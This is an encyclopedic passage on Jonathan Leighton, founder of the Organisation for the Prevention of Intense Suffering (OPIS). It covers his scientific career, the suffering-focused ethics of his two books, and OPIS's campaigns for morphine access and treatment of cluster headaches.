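# Jonathan Leighton: scientific training, writing on ethics, and founding OPIS

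## Scientific training and early career, 1988 to 2007

Jonathan Leighton is a writer and campaigner on ethics who trained as a biochemist. In 2016 he founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a Swiss non-profit association with its official seat in Geneva, and he is its executive director. He comes from Montreal, lives in Lausanne, and has written two books, *The Battle for Compassion* (2011) and *The Tango of Ethics* (2023).

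OPIS calls itself a "think-and-do tank", meaning that it develops ideas and campaigns for them. It wants society to make preventing the intense suffering of all sentient beings its highest ethical priority. Sentient beings are those, human or not, that can have experiences such as pain or pleasure. OPIS uses "intense suffering" to mean suffering so severe that it can make life unbearable, such as that caused by torture or some diseases, rather than ordinary hardship. Leighton, writing as jonleighton on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OPIS has concentrated on access to morphine for people with terminal cancer and to psychedelics for people with cluster headaches, which are repeated attacks of extreme one-sided head pain.

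Leighton's views belong to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. He has also long had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Effective altruists disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness, and not all of them hold suffering-focused views.

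Most of the public information about Leighton's career before 2007 comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations, booksellers and a podcast. Much of their wording probably comes from Leighton himself, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. The fullest is *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, an unsigned profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. It is the only one that dates his degrees and early jobs. It also mentions an OPIS publication of June 2025, so it describes these events some two to four decades later.

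### Education

Leighton earned a Bachelor of Arts in biochemical sciences from Harvard University in 1988 and a doctorate in biochemistry from the University of Basel in 1995, according to a Lifeboat Foundation profile. According to the same profile, a first-grade teacher in Montreal predicted that Leighton would become a philosopher, but an affinity for science and a strong scientific presence in the family led towards biology instead. In the notes to a Sentientism podcast interview, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, Leighton mentions a physicist father and an upbringing that encouraged a "naturalistic, mechanistic" way of thinking.

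At Harvard he explored philosophy and psychology alongside his science courses. He had persistent doubts about laboratory work but kept to his original plan of a career in biology, partly because of an early interest in improving wellbeing through biomedical research, according to Olbios, a website that lists him as its correspondent in Switzerland. His two degrees were seven years apart. According to Olbios, he moved to Switzerland after Harvard and before the doctorate, and no biography gives a more precise date.

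The biographies differ slightly on the field Leighton trained in. The author note on Amazon's page for *The Tango of Ethics* says Leighton trained as a "research molecular biologist", and the Sentientism notes mention a doctorate in molecular biology, while the Lifeboat Foundation and Olbios both give the field as biochemistry. The two fields overlap so much that these descriptions hardly conflict, and the one piece of published research that seems to be Leighton's would fit either.

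### The ATM1 paper

In 1995 *The EMBO Journal* published *An ABC transporter in the mitochondrial inner membrane is required for normal growth of yeast*, by J. Leighton and Gottfried Schatz. Schatz was a biochemist at the University of Basel who spent most of his career studying mitochondria, the compartments where cells release energy from food.

ABC transporters are membrane proteins that move particular substances across the membrane, using energy from the molecule ATP. "ABC" stands for "ATP-binding cassette", the part of the protein that holds ATP. By 1995 biologists knew many members of the family, but nobody had identified one in mitochondria. Leighton and Schatz set out to find one in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*.

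Their search relied on certain short sequences in the ATP-binding part that are much the same from one ABC transporter to the next. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes huge numbers of copies of a stretch of DNA. It needs two primers, which are short synthetic strands that attach at either end of that stretch. When the primers match sequences common to a gene family, the reaction will copy pieces of family members that nobody has described before.

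The reaction yielded ten DNA fragments that resembled known ABC genes. Such a resemblance is not enough to determine where in the cell a protein works or whether the cell needs it, so Leighton and Schatz disrupted five of the corresponding genes to produce null mutants, strains in which the gene no longer functions, and examined the effects on the yeast. One mutant barely grew on rich medium, which supplies many nutrients ready-made, and did not grow at all on minimal medium, where yeast has to make most of its own building blocks.

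They named the missing gene ATM1, after "ABC transporter of mitochondria". It encodes a protein of 694 amino acids. They classed the protein as a putative half-transporter, which has half the parts of a complete ABC transporter and must pair with a second copy to work. A signal at one end of the protein directs it to the mitochondria, where it sits in the inner membrane with its ATP-splitting part facing the matrix, the innermost space.

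Cells without a working ATM1 gene had unstable mitochondrial DNA. Their mitochondria were white because they completely lacked cytochromes, the coloured, iron-containing proteins on which respiration depends. Leighton and Schatz could claim that the ATM1 protein was the first ABC transporter found in mitochondria. They could also claim that it was the only one then known from experiments to be necessary for normal cell growth in any eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus). Nobody yet knew what the protein carried across the membrane.

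Later research showed that yeast needs Atm1 to equip proteins outside the mitochondria with iron–sulfur clusters, small groups of iron and sulfur atoms on which many enzymes depend, as Li, Hendricks and colleagues explain in *Structures of Atm1 provide insight into [2Fe-2S] cluster export from mitochondria* (2022). When the gene fails, iron builds up inside the mitochondria. In humans, mutations in the counterpart gene, ABCB7, cause X-linked sideroblastic anaemia, a severe disease in which red blood cells do not mature. Li and colleagues propose that Atm1 transports an iron–sulfur cluster bound to the small molecule glutathione, but according to *Glutathione binding to the plant AtAtm3 transporter* (2022), the precise cargo is still unknown.

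Identifying the paper's J. Leighton as the founder of OPIS is an inference. The surname and initial match, the paper came out in the year of the doctorate, and the co-author worked at the university that awarded it. None of the biographies mentions the paper, the gene or Schatz. Academia Europaea's *Publications G. Schatz*, a list drawn from PubMed, includes the article as the only one with Leighton, and also gives just the initial. Matching by initial can be unreliable, since the same list includes papers on yeast mitochondria, the magnetism of metal surfaces and hepatitis B, presumably by different people called G. Schatz. For Leighton, though, the date, field and city also match, and a coincidence on all of these would be surprising.

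### Leaving research

The Lifeboat Foundation profile links Leighton's departure from academic research to the subject of the doctorate, which was far from any direct application to human wellbeing. Leighton also had doubts about laboratory work, which had begun at Harvard. If the ATM1 paper came out of the doctorate, the complaint is easy to understand, because in 1995 ATM1 was known as a gene whose loss stunted yeast, and its connection with a human blood disease was found later.

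Olbios instead emphasizes that Leighton was increasingly drawn to a "bigger question", how to create a gentler and more compassionate society. Both accounts are retrospective and seem to come from Leighton's side, but they can easily both be true, since they explain different decisions. Distaste for the laboratory and a remote subject would be enough to make someone give up an academic career. An interest in how society should work explains the later turn to writing about ethics, but that came twelve years after the doctorate. Neither account explains why Leighton next worked for a perfume company, which was no closer to relieving suffering than the yeast research had been.

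Leighton's break with science was less abrupt than the Lifeboat profile suggests. He seems to have left the university first and given up research only later. According to his author note on Amazon, he worked as a scientist on the molecular basis of the sense of smell.

### Fragrance and communications work

The biographies disagree most about the years between the doctorate and 2007. The oldest is *Jonathan Leighton* by GBS Schweiz, a Swiss think tank on science and ethics whose advisory council Leighton joined in 2014. Its page carries articles from March 2015 and does not mention OPIS. The Olbios text must be later, since it names OPIS, but it describes a new book as still in progress, so it predates *The Tango of Ethics*. The Amazon note accompanied that book in January 2023. A German bookseller's page, preigu's *The Tango of Ethics*, repeats the note in full, so it is not an independent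 source.

| Biography | Approximate date | Work in industry | Work in communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Schweiz | 2015 | Research and training in the pharma and fragrance industries | Global health, for clients like the Gates Foundation |
| Olbios | 2016 to 2022 | Research and marketing in the fragrance industry | One Geneva agency, for the Gates Foundation and other global health and biotech clients |
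| Amazon | 2023 | Scientist studying the molecular basis of smell | Global health and biotech |
| Lifeboat Foundation | 2025 or later | Several years in the Swiss fragrance industry; marketing manager at Givaudan, 1998 to 2003 | Two years at a Geneva agency with a Gates Foundation mandate; senior consultant at Rochat & Partners, 2005 to 2007 |

No biography has an entry for 1995 to 1998. Leighton's research on smell and his time in the pharmaceutical industry, which only GBS Schweiz mentions, are both undated and may belong to those years. The Lifeboat Foundation says that during his years in fragrance he worked with perfumers and tried to understand the molecular basis of smell, then lists his post as marketing manager at Givaudan, a leading fragrance company. He could have done the research before 1998, or for Givaudan in an earlier or parallel role. The marketing job itself seems fairly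 well supported. Olbios also mentions marketing, and in 1999, a year after the job began, Leighton completed the International Marketing Program at INSEAD, a business school in France.

The shorter biographies seem to include only the parts of this history that suit the occasion. The author note for *The Tango of Ethics* omits marketing but keeps the science and the global health work, which are most relevant to a book on suffering. The GBS Schweiz biography lists "training" where the Olbios one lists "marketing". "Training" may be a loose description of the same job or refer to a different one, and the dates in the Lifeboat profile do not show which.

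After Givaudan, Leighton moved into communications. His Lifeboat Foundation profile says that he spent two years at a Geneva agency that had just won the European mandate for the Gates Foundation, and that the work let him reconnect with issues he cared about. It then lists him as a senior consultant at Rochat & Partners, another Geneva communications agency, from 2005 to 2007, with clients mainly in global health and biotech.

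The Lifeboat profile may describe two agency jobs or the same job twice. If there were two, Leighton's two years at an unnamed agency would fit between his leaving Givaudan in 2003 and starting at Rochat & Partners in 2005, which matches the order in the profile. But he also spent about two years at Rochat & Partners, in the same city and line of work. Olbios mentions only one Geneva agency, with the Gates Foundation and "other clients in global health and biotech", which is close to the description of Rochat & Partners. If there was only one agency, the years from 2003 to 2005 are unaccounted for. A single agency is slightly more likely, because otherwise every other biography left out the second employer. This is still a guess, as no biography names the agency that held the Gates mandate.

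Either way, this was Leighton's first paid work on health since his doctorate, unless the undated pharmaceutical job came earlier. He left Rochat & Partners in 2007 and has worked independently in Lausanne and Geneva as a writer, speaker and consultant since October of that year.

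## Leighton's move into ethics and the argument of the two books

Leighton had been working independently for almost four years when Algora Publishing released *The Battle for Compassion: Ethics in an Apathetic Universe* in September 2011.

The author note printed with the publisher's description of *The Battle for Compassion* appears to date from 2011, which would make it older than the biographies compared above, and it helps clarify two points in them. It lists research, marketing and training management among Leighton's jobs in industry, so "training" and "marketing" were probably both accurate. According to the note, he also worked for the Gates Foundation as a senior consultant at Geneva's largest public relations agency. He held that title at Rochat & Partners, so there was probably only one agency.

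### The first book and the film

In the first book, Leighton asks "What matters?" According to the jacket biography on preigu, he approaches the question methodically, using findings from physics, biology, psychology and philosophy. According to the publisher's description, he also asks what forces drive the human species and what it would realistically take to preserve a future worth living in, and he treats threats to human existence and the persistence of intense suffering as closely linked problems with similar causes. His answer, as GBS Schweiz summarizes it, is that reducing human and animal suffering should be the highest ethical priority, and that people need new strategies to create a global system that meets universal needs.

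A short notice on the forum LessWrong, *‘The Battle for Compassion’*, calls the position "negative utilitarianism plus". Negative utilitarianism concentrates mainly or only on reducing suffering, and the "plus" meant that Leighton's version still valued existence. One reader commented that a view with any positive values is not negative utilitarianism. This objection is partly about the label, but it also raises the question of what the "plus" adds, which Leighton took up at more length in the second book.

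According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Leighton organised and hosted TEDxLausanne, a local conference in the TED format, from 2011 to 2012, and sat on the GBS advisory council from 2014 to 2016. GBS Schweiz's *The battle for compassion* (2015) provides some independent support for the council role, since it calls him "our advisor". That post announced a 20-minute film that Leighton had produced from the book, with French, Spanish and Arabic subtitles. The film's message was that civilisation should converge on preventing horrible suffering, wherever and whenever it occurs and in any sentient being.

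Leighton wrote about animal suffering in his first book but was not yet vegan when it came out. He told Sentientism that some effective altruists later asked him about veganism. He became vegetarian, and then fully vegan not long after a friend explained dairy farming to him. Looking back, he wondered why he had not done it earlier, and mentioned emotional and cultural attachments to certain foods and the habit of rejecting an argument because accepting it would require an unwelcome change. The conflict between reasoning and ordinary human attachment became the main theme of his second book.

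### Starting from experience

*The Tango of Ethics* appeared in January 2023. In *New book*, his announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leighton traces the book to some of his earliest conversations with effective altruists, ten years before. He thought people in the movement had brought common intuitions about "good", "bad" and "value" into rational arguments without examining them. He says many of the individual ideas are not new, and one of his main aims was to combine several of them into a single way of thinking.

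He restates much of the argument in a later paper, *Pragmatically reframing ethics*. There he sets aside words like "ought" and "should", which he thinks people often use to express feelings, to persuade, or to report what some moral theory requires. He asks instead which situations are better or worse, and what would change them. This makes him a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their outcomes, but he rejects moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

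Leighton seems to reject objective duties but not objective value. In the Sentientism interview, he said that people can say clearly whether a state is good or bad, but are on "shakier ground" when they judge actions. The paper calls a situation with less suffering "objectively better", other things being equal, which a moral realist could reasonably describe as a claim about objective value.

His first premise is that only subjective experience matters in itself. Without sentient beings, he argues, there would be nobody for anything to matter to, and even a complex, self-replicating system would be equivalent to a rock. Objects and institutions matter through their effects on beings that can feel. The thought experiment shows that nothing can matter without experience, but not quite that only experience matters in itself, since a sentient being may care about truth or independence for its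 own sake. Some related theories treat overriding a person's will as bad even when it causes no suffering.

Leighton defines suffering as an unpleasant, involuntary experience that its subject wants to be rid of. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jennifer Corns's proposal that suffering is significantly disrupted agency. He says a cluster headache is terrible partly because the patient cannot stop it, but also because of the raw sensation. Someone may also accept a lack of control calmly and not suffer. His definition can also include simple animals, which may have unpleasant experiences without having complex plans that could be disrupted.

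### Why suffering is urgent and happiness is not

The book's central claim is an asymmetry between suffering and happiness. Leighton argues that suffering has an inherent need for relief, while there is no comparable need to create happiness. A person in agony needs their state to change, but a contented person has no such need to become ecstatic, and a barren planet has no need to be filled with billions of happy inhabitants. People may want to settle the planet, but the desire is theirs and nothing on the planet requires it.

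He accepts that happiness is useful. It can suppress suffering in the moment or make occasional suffering easier to bear, and people who see others enjoying bliss they lack may suffer from frustration. In his view, though, happiness is urgent in these cases because it prevents suffering.

Leighton expects many readers to find this odd, and he attributes their reaction to evolution. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term "existence bias" for the human tendency to do almost anything to prolong existence. Minds that evolved to reproduce and expand would naturally think that more life is better. This explanation weakens that intuition less than he suggests, because aversion to pain evolved too, and he himself describes unpleasant sensations as a sign of danger to the organism. He therefore also needs to claim that the badness of suffering is evident in the experience itself, whatever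 its origin.

### Personal identity and concern for others

So far the argument says that suffering is urgent, but a selfish reader could still ask why other people's suffering should matter to them. Leighton's answer is that a separate, lasting self is an illusion. He distinguishes three views:

- Closed individualism, the ordinary view, holds that each person is a distinct entity that continues through life.
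- Open individualism holds that everyone is, in some sense, the same subject.
- Empty individualism holds that there are only momentary slices of consciousness.

Leighton regards open and empty individualism as two ways of looking at the same issue, and cites Buddhist traditions and the philosopher Derek Parfit in support. He argues that if no deep boundary separates one person from another, there is no rational basis for caring only about one's own suffering. Extreme suffering is then intolerable in itself, not just for the person who experiences it.

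Philosophers dispute this account of identity, and the ethical conclusion does not necessarily follow from it. Someone who came to believe that selves are momentary might care less about their own future instead of more about other people. But Leighton's case may not depend heavily on it. If suffering calls for relief because of how it feels, relief is equally urgent whoever is suffering, even if selves are real.

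The premise that the lasting self is an illusion also complicates Leighton's view that accepting pain voluntarily is fundamentally different from imposing it on others. If the premise is true, a person who accepts tomorrow's pain is arguably imposing it on someone else. Leighton still lives with the ordinary view of the self, saying that people draw much of the meaning in their lives from it and that both perspectives have to coexist.

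### Classical utilitarianism, negative utilitarianism and xNU+

In classical utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. This requires a common scale for the two, on which enough happiness can make up for any finite amount of suffering. Leighton thinks there is no such scale, because relieving agony and adding pleasure are responses to different kinds of situation.

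Negative utilitarianism ignores happiness or gives it much less weight than suffering. In its simplest form it still adds up suffering, so a vast number of pinpricks could be worse than one case of torture. Leighton also rejects this. In his view, literally unbearable suffering has a quality that no number of milder pains can match. He compares it to altitude sickness, which a climber can get on one Himalayan trek but not by walking up many small hills. Neurons that signal distress produce agony only if they fire together in one brain.

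He calls his framework xNU+. According to OPIS, "x" stands for extreme or intense suffering, "N" for negative, and "U" for utilitarian, but only in the sense of aiming for the greatest impact. The "+" stands for the recognition that people need and want happy, meaningful lives, and have moral intuitions that a workable ethic has to accommodate. Since the 2011 version was already "negative utilitarianism plus", the "x" seems to be the main addition to the name.

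| | Classical utilitarianism | Simple negative utilitarianism | xNU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | The greatest total of happiness minus suffering | The smallest total of suffering | Preventing suffering, with extreme suffering first |
| Can enough happiness offset extreme suffering? | Yes | No | No |
| Can enough mild suffering be worse than extreme suffering? | Yes | Yes | No |
| The wish to live and thrive | Counts through the happiness it brings | Counts if frustrating it causes suffering | Deserves respect, but on a different level from suffering |

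An example with invented numbers shows how the three views differ. Suppose a million people could each enjoy a mild pleasure worth 1 unit, but only if one person is tortured, which is worth minus 100,000 units. If *n* people each gain *p* units and the victim loses *t*, the classical total is *np* − *t*, which here is 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000. The total is positive, so a classical utilitarian would prefer this outcome to one with neither the pleasures nor the torture. If the torture were a hundred times worse, the total would be negative, but adding enough people who enjoy the pleasure would make it positive again.

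Leighton would reject the calculation from the start. Nobody was suffering for lack of the pleasures, so providing them was not urgent, while stopping the torture is of the highest urgency. Adding spectators would not change this. A simple negative utilitarian would agree with him here, because they would count only the torture.

They disagree if the million people are to be spared a mild headache, worth minus 1 unit each, instead of gaining a pleasure. The headaches now add up to ten times the torture, so the simple negative utilitarian would choose the torture, but Leighton would not. His view gives much less guidance when the intensities are closer, such as severe pain for ten people against somewhat worse pain for two. He says there is often no rational, non-arbitrary way to compare such cases, and that people have to fall back on solutions most of them find reasonable.

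### The tango

The title of *The Tango of Ethics* refers to the interplay between two ways of seeing the world, that of a human being who wants to live, thrive and find meaning, and that of a detached, rational agent who wants to prevent unbearable suffering. Leighton doesn't want either to win outright. He concedes that the metaphor may seem frustratingly vague, but says it rests on a firm commitment that "existence does not justify extreme suffering". He adds that people who already exist still have to balance the two views.

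He also has a practical reason for respecting intuitions. People who feel thwarted or unjustly treated suffer, and their frustration can lead to conflict and much worse suffering. By this reasoning, the "+" is mostly a means of reducing suffering in the long run, and a negative utilitarian could accept it without changing theories.

In the later paper, Leighton goes further and writes that a viable system must respect strong human intuitions about life even if the result is more extreme suffering. This makes the "+" a real constraint, so preventing extreme suffering does not always come first. He gives no rule for when the constraint should prevail, and given what he says about the limits of rationality, he probably does not think there is one. The framework is more humane as a result, but also harder to test, because a defender can attribute any unwelcome implication to the detached perspective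 and any exception to the human one.

Leighton thinks fewer constraints of this kind apply to animals, so compassion can focus on preventing their suffering and the birth of animals that would suffer intensely. He still would not allow experimenters to harm a few animals whenever they predicted a net benefit. He says that truly objective analyses are rare, and that giving individual animals stronger rights may lead to less extreme suffering in the long run.

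### Would an empty world be better?

Knutsson (2019) writes in *The world destruction argument* that the most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that it would favour destroying the world. A world without sentient beings has no suffering, and if happiness cannot compensate for suffering, it is hard to see what would be lost.

In the Sentientism interview, Leighton called it "an entirely valid perspective" that a universe without value would be better than one with enormous negative value. He said that someone who really understood extreme suffering would not necessarily have designed the world as it is, but that people already live in it, so the question is what they can reasonably do now. He denied that his view creates any obligation to take destructive steps, and said that humanity could have a flourishing future if it used technology correctly. In the book announcement,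 he adds that the only future it is reasonable to try to preserve is one that reflects the importance of preventing intense suffering.

The denial of an obligation is weaker than it sounds, because Leighton avoids the language of obligation throughout, so his framework contains no obligation to relieve suffering either. The "+" blocks the destructive conclusion instead, together with the practical point that violence and fear cause suffering. Leighton's premises do not include the view that ending the world would be terrible because it would cut off good lives. He only recommends respecting the people who feel that way.

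### Why should happiness carry no urgency?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, raises a different objection. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* quotes him asking why, if it is bad to create a life of suffering, it should not be good to create a flourishing one. He thinks any argument for the first claim would also be a good argument for the second.

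Leighton replies that only the suffering life contains something that needs to change. If nobody creates the happy person, nobody is deprived. He does not forbid people to create or value happiness, but says that doing so is not on the same level as relieving suffering. Leighton (2024) discussed the subject in *Unexpected value*, a recorded talk at an effective altruism conference in Australia, before an audience that included many people likely to disagree.

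To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill asks whether a happy life is good, and Leighton answers that it is not urgent, but something can be well worth doing without being urgent. Leighton connects the two questions by definition, since his book describes what matters ethically as what there is an inherent urgency to change. Readers who accept that definition will find the asymmetry almost unavoidable, but anyone who thinks ethics also includes bringing about good things has no reason to accept the definition. The example of the barren planet is unlikely to persuade them, because they can agree that the planet needs nothing and still think that filling it with happy lives would be an improvement.

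### Where does "extreme" begin?

If no amount of mild pain can equal extreme suffering, the boundary between them matters a great deal. Leighton's main criterion for unbearable suffering is that it would make the person prefer, in that moment, to end their life. He rates suffering on a scale from 0 to 10, with severe suffering starting at about 7 and extreme suffering at about 9.

These criteria do not match exactly. Leighton suggests that researchers could define 10 as the point at which someone would choose to die, which would leave suffering at 9 extreme but not quite unbearable. He recognises that people use the scale differently. Patients with cluster headaches, for example, rate other pains lower because they know how bad pain can get. He also suggests calibrating the scale with data from many people who have each experienced several sources of suffering.

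Better measurement would not answer the objection in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that even the worst torture is only as bad as a large number of headaches. Arguments of this type commonly proceed by small steps. An hour of torture for one person seems less bad than very slightly milder torture for a thousand people, which seems less bad than something milder again for a million. After enough steps, the comparison is between torture and headaches. To reject this conclusion, Leighton has to say that at some step a tiny reduction in intensity outweighs any increase in the number of people.

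Leighton can point to the moment when a person would rather die as a real change, not just a number on a scale. The altitude analogy helps less, because altitude sickness comes on gradually and at different heights in different people. The analogy shows that some harms do not add up across separate occasions, but not that there is a sharp line. He could accept a blurred boundary, which would suit his view that many comparisons have no precise answer, but he would then have no clear verdict on cases near it.

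Other philosophers have defended or examined similar thresholds. A *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's "The weight of suffering" describes the view that no amount of wellbeing in other people can counterbalance a certain level of suffering in one life. Mogensen shows that a few plausible premises lead to this view, but also examines its disturbing implications and ways to reject it. His threshold concerns suffering over a lifetime, whereas Leighton's concerns its intensity at a given moment, so Leighton's covers someone with a mostly good life and short attacks of unbearable pain.

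Relying on the sufferer's judgement creates another problem, which Vinding raises about a related view in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. One person might judge in the moment that no happiness could outweigh their agony, while another might judge that their pleasure outweighs even the worst agony. These judgements cannot both be right. Vinding doubts that such pleasures exist, but this psychological claim is not a reason to trust sufferers over people in ecstasy. Leighton would probably appeal to urgency, since the person in ecstasy does not need rescuing.

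### Reception

Independent reviews of either book are hard to find. The LessWrong notice of the first is short, and its writer says the book does not reflect their own views. The comments under Leighton's announcement of the second are friendly, but they come from people who were looking forward to reading it.

The praise that Leighton and the Lifeboat Foundation quote comes from promotional endorsements of *The Tango of Ethics*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls the book well researched. Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and writes on suffering-focused ethics, praises it as radical yet pragmatic. Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, says that nearly everyone should give much more weight to preventing severe suffering, and that the book has "many highly suggestive arguments" for this. Crisp's claim is considerably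 weaker than Leighton's, and a classical utilitarian who thinks people underestimate how bad severe suffering is could agree with it.

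## Founding OPIS and campaigning for pain relief

Leighton founded OPIS in 2016, five years after his first book came out. About two years later, in *Relieving extreme physical pain in humans*, he described it as a small organisation that he had founded both to promote the prevention of suffering as an ethical priority and to work on particular causes of suffering. OPIS names no co-founders or board members in its description of itself. One known member of its advisory board is Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who studies consciousness at the Qualia Research Institute.

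OPIS is tax-exempt in Switzerland as a public-benefit organisation and runs on private donations, some of them raised through public appeals. In *Help OPIS prevent intense suffering*, Leighton told donors that the organisation's projects depended on them. OPIS (2024) held another online fundraiser that autumn.

OPIS focuses on "intense" suffering because people accept some ordinary suffering, which can help them to grow or to enjoy later happiness. It says it supports all efforts to reduce suffering, but focusing on the worst keeps attention on the most urgent cases. It includes animals because it holds that equal degrees of suffering matter equally, whoever experiences them. OPIS says that, because there are so many animals on factory farms, work on animal suffering can often achieve the most for a given amount of money.

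Its first campaigns were nevertheless for people in pain. OPIS says that a pragmatic approach has to address human suffering too. The two causes it chose also suited a small organisation, because in both cases OPIS believed that an effective drug already existed and that the law was a major reason patients could not get it. People could support either campaign without accepting Leighton's view that happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering, since he could argue that almost any ethical theory gives high priority to relieving agony.

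### Why patients go without morphine

Morphine is cheap and easy to produce, and the World Health Organization (WHO) lists it as an essential medicine. Yet Dainius Pūras, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to health, wrote in 2015 that about four fifths of the world's population lacked adequate access to opioid pain relief. In *Ending the Agony*, a short guide for policymakers, Leighton (2018) blamed medicine's long neglect of suffering and an exaggerated fear of misuse.

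Some governments allow only certain doctors to prescribe morphine. They may also limit the dose or length of a prescription, require forms that are hard to obtain, or make patients register. Doctors face heavy penalties for mistakes, and few pharmacies can or will dispense the drug. Even where morphine is available, doctors and patients may fear addiction, regard the drug as a death sentence, or believe dying people should stay as conscious as possible and endure their pain.

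Leighton responds to fears of addiction by citing figures from the Global Commission on Drug Policy. Among patients with no history of substance misuse who took opioids for pain, 0.43% misused them and 0.05% became dependent, though the commission acknowledged that research was limited. He also quotes the UN's narcotics control board, which reported in 2009 that almost no narcotic drugs leaked from the legal market to the illegal one. Leakage was this low under the strict controls that Leighton wants to relax, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without them. He attributes the opioid epidemic in the United States largely to aggressive marketing and over-prescription, and says it has little to do with the care of dying patients.

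Leighton also asks readers to imagine that cancer and AIDS patients everywhere already had enough morphine. He argues that no reasonable policymaker would then take it away because of some associated problems; they would address the problems instead. He concludes that part of the resistance is status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements because they exist.

The guide's practical model is Hospice Africa Uganda, which the doctor Anne Merriman founded in 1993. Uganda has too few doctors, so the hospice trains nurses and clinical officers to prescribe oral morphine. It also favours making the liquid centrally from imported powder, which lowers the cost and makes distribution easier to control. According to Leighton, people who want to misuse morphine are not interested in the liquid form. He recommends that governments copy both measures, set up a working group on pain relief, and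 run information campaigns to reduce the stigma.

### The Human Rights Council event

Leighton wrote the guide for an event in Geneva during the 37th session of the UN Human Rights Council. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018) dates the event to 14 March 2018. OPIS and International Doctors for Healthier Drug Policies (IDHDP) organised it as a side event, a meeting held alongside the official session that takes no decisions for the council. IDHDP's director, Sebastian Saville, commented on the guide, as did Katherine Pettus, Emmanuel Luyirika and one other person.

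According to IDHDP's *Morphine as a human right* (2018), there were four expert speakers:

- Jim Cleary, a doctor who directed the Pain & Policy Studies Group
- Marie-Charlotte Bouësseau, an adviser at the WHO
- Heloísa Broggiato, a doctoral researcher studying access to opioids in Brazil
- Cécile Choudja Ouabo, a doctor who helped to lead a children's palliative care programme at Médecins du Monde Suisse

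Leighton sets out the legal argument more fully in *Why access to morphine is a human right*. He thinks people created human rights to help guarantee that everyone can meet their basic needs, and have gradually extended them. He does not think these rights exist independently of institutions. He considers it a basic flaw that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to "dignity" but contains no explicit right to be free of preventable suffering. He derives that right from the right to health and medical care and the right to freedom from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

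UN experts had already made both connections. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights treats access to essential medicines as part of the right to health. Juan Méndez, then the Special Rapporteur on torture, wrote in 2013 that states that condemn patients to unnecessary pain "may also violate" the prohibition of torture and ill-treatment. Leighton goes a little further in saying that the failure to provide pain medication is now acknowledged to be a human rights violation. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose reports do not bind governments.

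Leighton presents the legal argument as a supplement to his ethics. For him, the reason to supply morphine is the patient's pain, and human rights law is an "additional legal and persuasive tool" for governments that the pain alone has not moved. In a resolution passed on 23 March 2018, the Human Rights Council noted with concern that controlled medicines were scarce in many countries. Leighton cites the resolution but does not claim that the side event influenced it.

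### Burkina Faso

The event did lead to new contacts. Leighton says that Hospice Burkina, the palliative care association of Burkina Faso, and the Latin American Association for Palliative Care approached OPIS because of its advocacy. The anaesthesiologist Martin Lankoandé had founded Hospice Burkina in 2017 and trained in palliative care with Merriman's organisation in Uganda. He wanted a national conference to bring together everyone whose agreement a palliative care system would need.

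The health ministry turned down Hospice Burkina's request for money. OPIS then raised €10,000 online, according to *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* (Lankoandé, Ouédraogo and colleagues, 2021). Its appeal, *Stop the pain in Burkina Faso*, cited Uganda as evidence that the problem could be solved. OPIS also worked on a document making the case to the ministry and on a draft strategy for access to morphine. Lankoandé had previously worked with the new health minister, Léonie Claudine Lougué.

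About 100 people attended the conference in Ouagadougou on 2 and 3 December 2019. According to OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*, the first day consisted of talks, including one by Leighton on ethics and human rights, and on the second day working groups revised draft strategies for legislation, education and access to medicine. The day before the conference, some of the organisers had visited two cancer patients at home. *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso*, by Leighton, Lankoandé and Merriman, reports that one of the patients, Mamadou, was in agony and died a week later.

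Hospice Burkina's account supports the main facts about the fundraising and the conference. It also reports some progress by August 2021, despite delays from the pandemic. The ministry had ordered 5 kg of morphine powder to make into syrup, the National Assembly was considering a law on the right to palliative care, and services were starting in the capital. But the country still had no national strategy for palliative care and nobody at the ministry in charge of it. Ministers changed often, so campaigners had to keep starting again.

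The evidence for two other results comes from OPIS or from work Leighton co-wrote. One is the minister's promise at the conference to carry out its recommendations. The other is the launch of a process to introduce a national palliative care programme with access to morphine, which OPIS says resulted from the collaboration. The second is consistent with what Hospice Burkina reported in 2021, but launching a process is a modest achievement when the strategy itself is missing.

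Progress since then seems to have been slow. In a later project, supported by a small grant from the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care (IAHPC), organisers trained 33 people in basic palliative care, exceeding their target of 15, five in each of three municipalities. GlobalGiving's *Changing the World One Bedside at a Time* also mentions unexpected difficulties and government setbacks. According to IAHPC's *It's a Start!*, access to palliative care was limited in Burkina Faso. Leighton told the conference in 2019 that its success would ultimately depend on how many patients it spared from pain, but none of these accounts gives that number.

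### The cluster headache campaign

After its work on morphine, OPIS turned to cluster headaches. Leighton wrote in *OPIS initiative on access to psilocybin* that this was because of the potential to dramatically improve many patients' lives. Attacks last 15 minutes to 3 hours and can recur eight or more times a day. About 85% of patients have the episodic form, with bouts of one to three months once or twice a year. The rest have the chronic form, with little or no break. Around half of patients report suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychedelics in Cluster Headaches Break the Pain Cycle* (Paquette, Tolliday and colleagues, 2026).

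Oxygen and injected sumatriptan can stop an attack, and verapamil can make attacks less frequent. But some patients do not respond, and the two drugs can affect the heart. Leighton has written that no medication adequately treats the condition. Paquette and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 20% of chronic cases resist treatment, although a patient whose treatment counts as working may still have very painful attacks.

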